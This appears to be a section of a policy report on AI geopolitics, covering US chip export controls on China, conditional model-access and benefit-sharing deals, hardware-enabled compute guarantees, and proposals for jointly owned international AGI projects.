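The best evidence that chip controls work comes from the people they target. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. One practitioner told the Asia Society that Huawei's chips were "less than H100", referring to a chip Nvidia launched in 2022. Chinese companies also rent foreign chips offshore, which they would have little reason to do if they could do as well with domestic ones.

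A large advantage in chips still gives only a short lead when progress is fast. If the leaders' effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more chips, grows tenfold each year, a developer with a fifth as much is about eight months behind, and one with half as much is less than four months behind. Published research and distillation shorten the gap further. Chip controls may therefore be working even if the lag is only three months, since without them it might have been close to zero. A three-month lag may also matter more than it used to, because models now improve more in that time.

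The controls have also pushed Chinese companies to adapt. According to a Brookings commentary cited by BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, developers short of chips and money concentrated on efficiency, accepting slightly less precise calculations in return for speed, and many published their weights to attract users. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that open release lets programmers around the world improve Chinese models, which makes up for some of the missing hardware. In December 2025 a Chinese state laboratory announced a complete set of domestic chips and software for training models, according to ETO's *U.S. takes a cut of H200 sales* (2026), though the announcement alone does not show that a frontier model can be trained on it.

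China already wanted its own chips before the American controls. Beijing set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the main controls. But the controls changed the market, because a Chinese cloud company that would have bought from Nvidia now has to consider Huawei, and any purchase helps pay for Huawei's next chip. President Trump's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China the H200, with the US government taking a share of the revenue, followed the opposite logic, since sales keep Chinese customers attached to American technology. But sales also give those customers more computing power now, so Washington cannot fully keep them attached while also limiting their computing power.

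China's atomic bomb shows how the two effects can combine. The Soviet Union helped China with uranium enrichment and promised it a sample bomb, then withdrew the promise in June 1959 and its experts in 1960. Chinese engineers named their bomb project 596, after the year and month of the refusal, and tested a bomb in October 1964. The cut-off probably delayed them, since they had to finish the work alone, but it did not stop them, partly because they had already received so much help. Afterwards, Moscow had no influence over the programme.

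Chip controls probably follow a similar pattern, securing a real lead for some years but leaving a more independent rival. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how close AI is to giving someone a decisive advantage. People who expect this within three years will care little about Huawei's position in ten, while those who expect decades of ordinary competition should worry more about creating a second chip industry that Washington can't influence.

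Restricting access to a particular model delays the spread of a capability for less time than chip controls do, but the delay can be valuable if people use it. Zhipu's model came about five months after Mythos Preview, so defenders had that long to find and fix flaws before anyone could download such a tool. American banks had access early in that period, but European banks, many of which run old software and deal with American banks every day, had none for at least the first two months.

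## Access without transfer: conditional deals and joint projects

Foreigners who use an AI model without having its weights can lose access overnight, as Anthropic's foreign customers did in June 2026. Researchers have proposed several ways to make that access more dependable, including subsidies tied to safety rules, chips that enforce an agreement, and companies or laboratories that many countries would own jointly.

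### Why a good offer can fail

Suppose renting a frontier model is worth 10 a year to a country, but there is a 20% chance each year that the supplier will cut off access. If that happens, the country gets no benefit that year and loses 15, because the hospitals and tax offices that relied on the model have to rebuild their systems. The expected value of renting is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15, or 5 a year. If a weaker model of its own would be worth 6 a year after costs, the country does better to build one.

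The supplier worries about misuse. Suppose it expects to gain 4 a year in fees and goodwill, but there is a 10% chance that the customer will use the model for something like a cyberattack, in which case the supplier would lose 50. The deal is then worth −1 to the supplier. If a switch let it halve that loss by quickly cutting off an attacker's access, the deal would be worth 1.5. But the customer would then prefer its own model, so one side refuses the deal whether or not it includes a switch.

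Both sides would gain if the supplier could promise to use the switch only against attackers. In this example, the customer would accept once the risk of a cut-off fell below 16%. But no court can make the American government restore a service, and a president who signs a promise cannot bind the next one. The customer also cannot prove that it will never misuse the model.

Dependence makes this worse over time. If the customer closes its own programme and runs more public services on the rented model, the loss from a cut-off might rise from 15 to 30. Access would then be worth only 2 a year, but the customer would have no alternative, which would make the coercion Dennis and colleagues warn about easier. A government that expects this may keep an inferior programme going as insurance.

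One remedy is to let an outside body decide when a cut-off is justified, which should make arbitrary cut-offs rarer. Another is to reduce the harm a cut-off does. If a second supplier reduced the loss from 15 to 5, access would be worth 7 and the country would rent. The nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan works this way. A country can't stockpile a model's answers to future questions, but it can keep an open-weight model installed as a backup.

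These remedies would probably not persuade China to give up its programme. China's best models are only about three months behind the American ones, so renting would add little, and its leaders also value not depending on a rival. Countries far from the frontier have much more to gain from renting, but less bargaining power because they have no good alternative.

### Resources, access or money

Dennis and colleagues, in their report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, divide benefit sharing into three approaches.

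| Approach | What moves | Who decides how to use it | What the supplier can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Compute, training, data, methods | Mostly the recipient | Rented compute, but not skills, data or methods |
| Access | Use of a finished model | The recipient, within the supplier's rules | Accounts, but not downloaded weights |
| Proceeds | Cash or shares in AI companies | The recipient, or a fund that pays for projects | Future payments |

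A country that wants its own AI industry gains most from shared resources. Governments could jointly pay for a large computer and award time on it to researchers from many countries, much as physicists share the accelerators at CERN. So far, most of the public computers that governments have paid for are in rich places such as the United States, Britain and the European Union.

A poorer country also needs several resources at once. A university in Ethiopia with a thousand free chips would still need engineers to use them, and trained engineers often leave. Only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there in 2022. If trainees can't find jobs at home, a training scheme for poor countries may mostly supply staff to companies in California.

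Resources are the riskiest thing for rivals to share, because compute is dual-use. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could classify customers' workloads to check that nobody is training a dangerous model on shared compute. Data is sometimes much safer to share. For example, the AI company Cohere has collected text in dozens of neglected languages, which could help a developer in Nigeria but would be of little use to an army.

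Sharing access to a model spares the recipient the cost of training one, and the supplier can start immediately. The main obstacle in poor countries is price. In January 2025, putting a million tokens (pieces of words) into one of Anthropic's models and getting a million out cost about $18. That was 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Companies could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix does, though some customers elsewhere would disguise their location to get the lower price. OpenAI introduced a cheaper plan in India in August 2025. Governments could also subsidise access, as donors do for vaccines through the international partnership Gavi.

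American companies were not offering China this kind of access in January 2025, when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded it from their services. A supplier could leave out the capabilities that matter most to national security, but Dennis and colleagues doubt that this would be easy, and the remaining service might be much less useful. Tools that protect both sides would be easier to share. The United States already gives other governments, including China's, tracking data that helps satellites avoid collisions. An AI service that detected new epidemics could be shared in a similar way.

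AI companies can share their proceeds without handing over any capability. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, they would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a set fraction of the world's economic output. A company may sign readily while such profits look remote, but it will have a strong reason to get out of the promise if it earns them. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and promised the excess to its non-profit parent, but it removed the cap when it restructured in 2025.

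Governments could tax AI profits and spend the money on foreign aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income. A better idea may be an international fund that buys shares in AI companies and distributes the dividends. Its payments would tend to rise as AI became more profitable, which might also be when workers in poorer countries were losing the most business to AI. The fund would own its shares, so a company could not cancel them as easily as a donor can cut its aid budget.

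Money suits poorer countries because they can spend it on whatever they need most. It is less useful for a deal between the United States and China, because Congress is unlikely to vote to send AI profits to Beijing, and a Chinese government worried about American weapons would not accept dividends as a substitute for its own AI.

### Benefits in return for safety rules

A supplier can also offer benefits in exchange for accepting safety rules. A country might agree to protect model weights, report large training runs and keep dangerous models from outsiders in return for cheap access or compute. Without these benefits, it might not join, because the rules could hold back its own AI industry while most of the safety benefit went to other countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty made a similar trade over nuclear energy.

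Such a deal could also make countries less eager to race, because a government that expects a dependable share of the gains loses less if another country wins. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, this would lower enmity, which makes each team more careful. But paying in technology can have the opposite effect. Dennis and colleagues point out that a country far behind might stay out of a race it can't win, then enter once shared technology has brought it closer. Money and finished services are therefore better payments for restraint than chips or training methods.

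Small steps would limit what each side could lose if the other broke the deal early on. For example, a country could pause its largest training runs but keep its laboratories, and restart the runs if the promised access stopped. The supplier could provide access one month at a time, after inspectors had confirmed that the pause was still in place. Restarting would help the country less, however, if the supplier had used the pause to pull far ahead.

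Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, fear that deals like these will leave recipients dependent. They argue that benefit sharing is becoming a tool of American-Chinese rivalry, much like foreign aid, and will probably concentrate power further. They cite global health, where countries have often supplied genetic material for research without receiving the resulting products. Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization in 2007 in protest at this. In 2011 the organisation's members agreed that companies using such samples would provide vaccines or other benefits in return.

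Indonesia got better terms because it had something the vaccine makers needed. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India might have similar leverage in AI, since it was OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025. Ethiopia has much less leverage, though it could bargain with other African countries as a group.

A supplier can also make an offer look more generous than it is. It could restrict a technology that companies were already selling, then present an exemption as a benefit. The fair comparison is with what the recipient country would have had if the supplier had done nothing.

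The criticism is strongest when the conditions have little to do with safety. Dennis and colleagues mention deals that would require a country to use only the supplier's cloud service or forbid it from developing competing models. A duty to protect dangerous weights from thieves is much easier to justify. But some conditions, such as a limit on large training runs, can both prevent an accident and protect the market leader. Recipients would have more reason to believe that the limit was meant for safety if American and Chinese companies had to obey it too.

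Recipients would also need a part in writing the rules. In 2024, a UN advisory body found that 118 countries had joined none of seven recent AI governance initiatives outside the UN.

### Chips that enforce a deal

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose hardware for situations where neither side trusts the other's promises. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed case with a second "guarantee processor" that would monitor everything going in and out. If somebody tried to open the case, sensors would trigger a mechanism that erased the device's secret keys and, if the designers wanted, destroyed the AI chip.

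Suppose two countries agree to limit training runs to 10<sup>26</sup> operations. During a run, each guarantee processor counts its chip's operations and attaches a signed record to any results it passes on. Other processors combine the records. At the end, the system issues a statement that the model took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, without revealing the exact number, the training data or the model's design. To show that it has no secret model above the limit, the chips' owner would have to account for all the work they had done. The processors could also be set to block a run that exceeded the limit.

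The devices could check other things too. Records of the training data could help show what a model was trained on. The time a chip took to respond to a trusted server would reveal roughly where the chip was, because signals take longer to travel farther.

The most relevant use is letting a rival run a model without copying it. The supplier would encrypt the weights so that only certain sealed devices in the customer's country could unlock them, and those devices would run the model without ever releasing its weights. The supplier couldn't read the customer's questions, and the customer couldn't remove the safeguards. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the supplier could also make this access impossible to withdraw. In the earlier example, that would raise the value of access from 5 to nearly 10.

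Software updates make the last part difficult. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the devices might have to install an update regularly, perhaps every three months, or stop working. Whoever approved the updates could then cut the customer off by withholding one. If both governments had to approve each update, neither could impose a change alone, but either could still make the devices stop working by refusing.

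Petrie and colleagues propose letting certain uses continue permanently, such as running one particular model with its safeguards. But then nobody could withdraw that model if it turned out to be dangerous. So even though the hardware can make a promise of permanent access believable, the supplier still has to decide whether the promise is wise.

A stronger rule would stop a developer from using a new model before sharing it with named partners. This could prevent one country from building up a secret lead. But somebody would have to hold the model and confirm that the partners will get it, like an agent who holds a buyer's money until a house sale goes through. Otherwise, the developer might send something useless, or the partner might take the model and refuse to pay. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says states would more likely enforce sharing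 by other means, perhaps with the recipient paying a market price.

Another option is to give each group of countries a veto over the largest new training runs. A country that was behind could then agree to a run in exchange for access to the result. A cruder version would let each group switch off much of the other's AI compute. That would give the weaker side real leverage, but it would also make a dispute over, say, Taiwan more frightening, because either side could shut down chips that the other's hospitals relied on.

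Petrie and colleagues accept that the devices can't determine what people do with a model's answers, such as whether a user means to repair a software flaw or exploit it. The devices also can't easily detect whether a developer has split one large system into several smaller models, each below the limit. Inspectors and intelligence agencies would still be needed for many tasks, such as searching for ordinary chips hidden in a secret data centre.

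Both sides would also have to trust the devices. China would worry about a hidden weakness in an American design, and people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of putting one in an encryption standard. The two countries could each build a guarantee processor and require the two outputs to match. They would still need a sealed case that both trusted, which might mean putting one country's case inside the other's.

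Factory checks would be much better at catching widespread tampering than a single altered device. One suggestion is to test one finished device in every thousand. If somebody put 1,000 altered devices into production, testers would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. But a thief might need only one altered device to extract a model's weights, and testers would miss it 99.9% of the time. The hardware is therefore better suited to limiting large training runs, which need thousands of chips, than to protecting weights held in a rival's country. A cautious supplier would start with an older model whose theft would do little harm.

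Nobody had built the whole system by April 2025, when Petrie and colleagues published their proposal. Some commercial chips could already encrypt data while processing it, and researchers had used this feature to test a model without revealing its weights to the tester or the test to the developer. But the encryption did not yet work across several AI chips at once. Petrie and colleagues expected it could take several years to make the devices secure enough and to develop good ways of checking complex claims. They hoped American export rules would create demand for such hardware, but the government dropped the main rule they had in mind in May 2025.

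Even with perfect devices, governments could abandon the agreement and make ordinary chips. Petrie and colleagues estimate that an agreement would be stable under three conditions: cheating gives a country at most a 75% chance of winning the race, uncoordinated development carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning is worth at most about 1.5 times as much as the agreement. If losing is worth nothing, the expected value of cheating at those limits is 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1, times the value of keeping the agreement. A leader who thought winning was worth ten times as much as the agreement would therefore cheat, unless the risk of catastrophe were far higher or the chance of winning far lower.

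### Joint projects and who would control them

Countries could also own an AI development project jointly, which would give each member a say in it as well as access to its results. Proposals differ on who would control the project, what a departing member could take, and why the leading country would join.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership between governments and companies. In its modest form, it would buy access from leading developers, pay for versions that suited poorer countries, and help local organisations use them. The companies would keep their weights, so a country that left would lose the service and take little technical knowledge with it. The United States would give up little by joining, and its companies would gain customers. Several of the proposal's authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which would be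 obvious suppliers.

In its ambitious form, the Collaborative would control its own frontier AI and offer membership to countries that accepted safety rules. It could use its models to repair software flaws around the world, and its existence might make countries less afraid of falling behind in a race. But the leader would have little reason to help create another frontier power, and members would need strict limits on who could move the model weights. The proposal also suggests excluding countries likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, and the United States would probably put China in that group. The modest version is a plausible way to help poorer countries, but neither version would do much to settle the rivalry.

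A more radical plan, the Multinational AGI Consortium, would create a single laboratory to develop the most advanced AI and ban such work everywhere else. Its members would govern the laboratory together and share the benefits. The plan resembles the Acheson-Lilienthal scheme for atomic energy. As long as governments enforced the ban, a scientist who left could not legally build a rival model elsewhere. But a government that withdrew could take its scientists home and, if it had enough chips, start its own programme. The other members would have no warning unless they kept track of its chips.

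The leader would have to close its own frontier projects, so it would join only if it feared the race more than it valued winning. American leaders who thought uncontrolled AI might kill everyone could accept such a bargain, but others would see little reason to. The plan also has the same problem as the Baruch Plan over who stops first.

*An international project to develop AGI*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, tentatively favours a joint project by a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. One possible model is Intelsat, the satellite organisation, where countries voted roughly in proportion to their investment. Its American member began with about 61% of the shares, so the United States could gain partners and money without giving up control. A similar arrangement for AI would appeal to Washington for the same reason, but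 would appeal less to its partners.

The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped set up a competing organisation. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* acknowledges that China would be less likely to join a coalition project than one led by the UN, and that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. More members would also make secrets harder to keep.

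Member countries' votes might give them little power once a joint project succeeded. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a first superintelligence project that might be able to disarm every other country and would then choose whether to return any power to them. If all the data centres were in Texas, France's votes could not stop the American government from taking them over. Putting the data centres in several countries would help, as would chips that needed approval from more than one government, but both would give every host country an opportunity to steal from the project or obstruct it.

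In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) describes a model in which one or more companies develop AGI and people and governments around the world can buy shares in them. The host government would set safety rules, the companies would have stronger corporate governance, and investors' shares would be better protected from government seizure. He calls the model "basically the status quo", or more exactly something the status quo partly resembles, and says he does not have very high conviction in it. He still thinks it compares well with a new Manhattan Project, CERN or Intelsat, especially if AGI might arrive soon, because it is more practical and fits better with existing incentives.

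The companies' managers and boards would run development within the host government's rules, and *Open global investment comparisons and critique* considers the United States the most likely host. An investor who sold would leave with money but no model weights, which makes exit much safer than in a joint laboratory. The leader would also give up very little, since American companies would gain capital and keep their technology. A Kenyan pension fund could profit from American AI without Kenya having to build a competitor.

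But most of the world's poor have hardly any savings to invest. A public fund would have to buy shares for them, which again raises the question of who would pay. Large investors might not get much influence, because companies can sell shares with few or no votes. The United States already reviews foreign investments for security risks and would probably not let the Chinese government buy a controlling stake in a frontier laboratory.

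Bostrom's model relies on property rights because they are familiar and courts have long enforced them. They are less reliable when governments are close to war. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. In a war over Taiwan, China would have to expect similar treatment of its American shares, and that is also when it would most fear American AI. It could reasonably buy the shares for the income, but it would still want its own laboratories.
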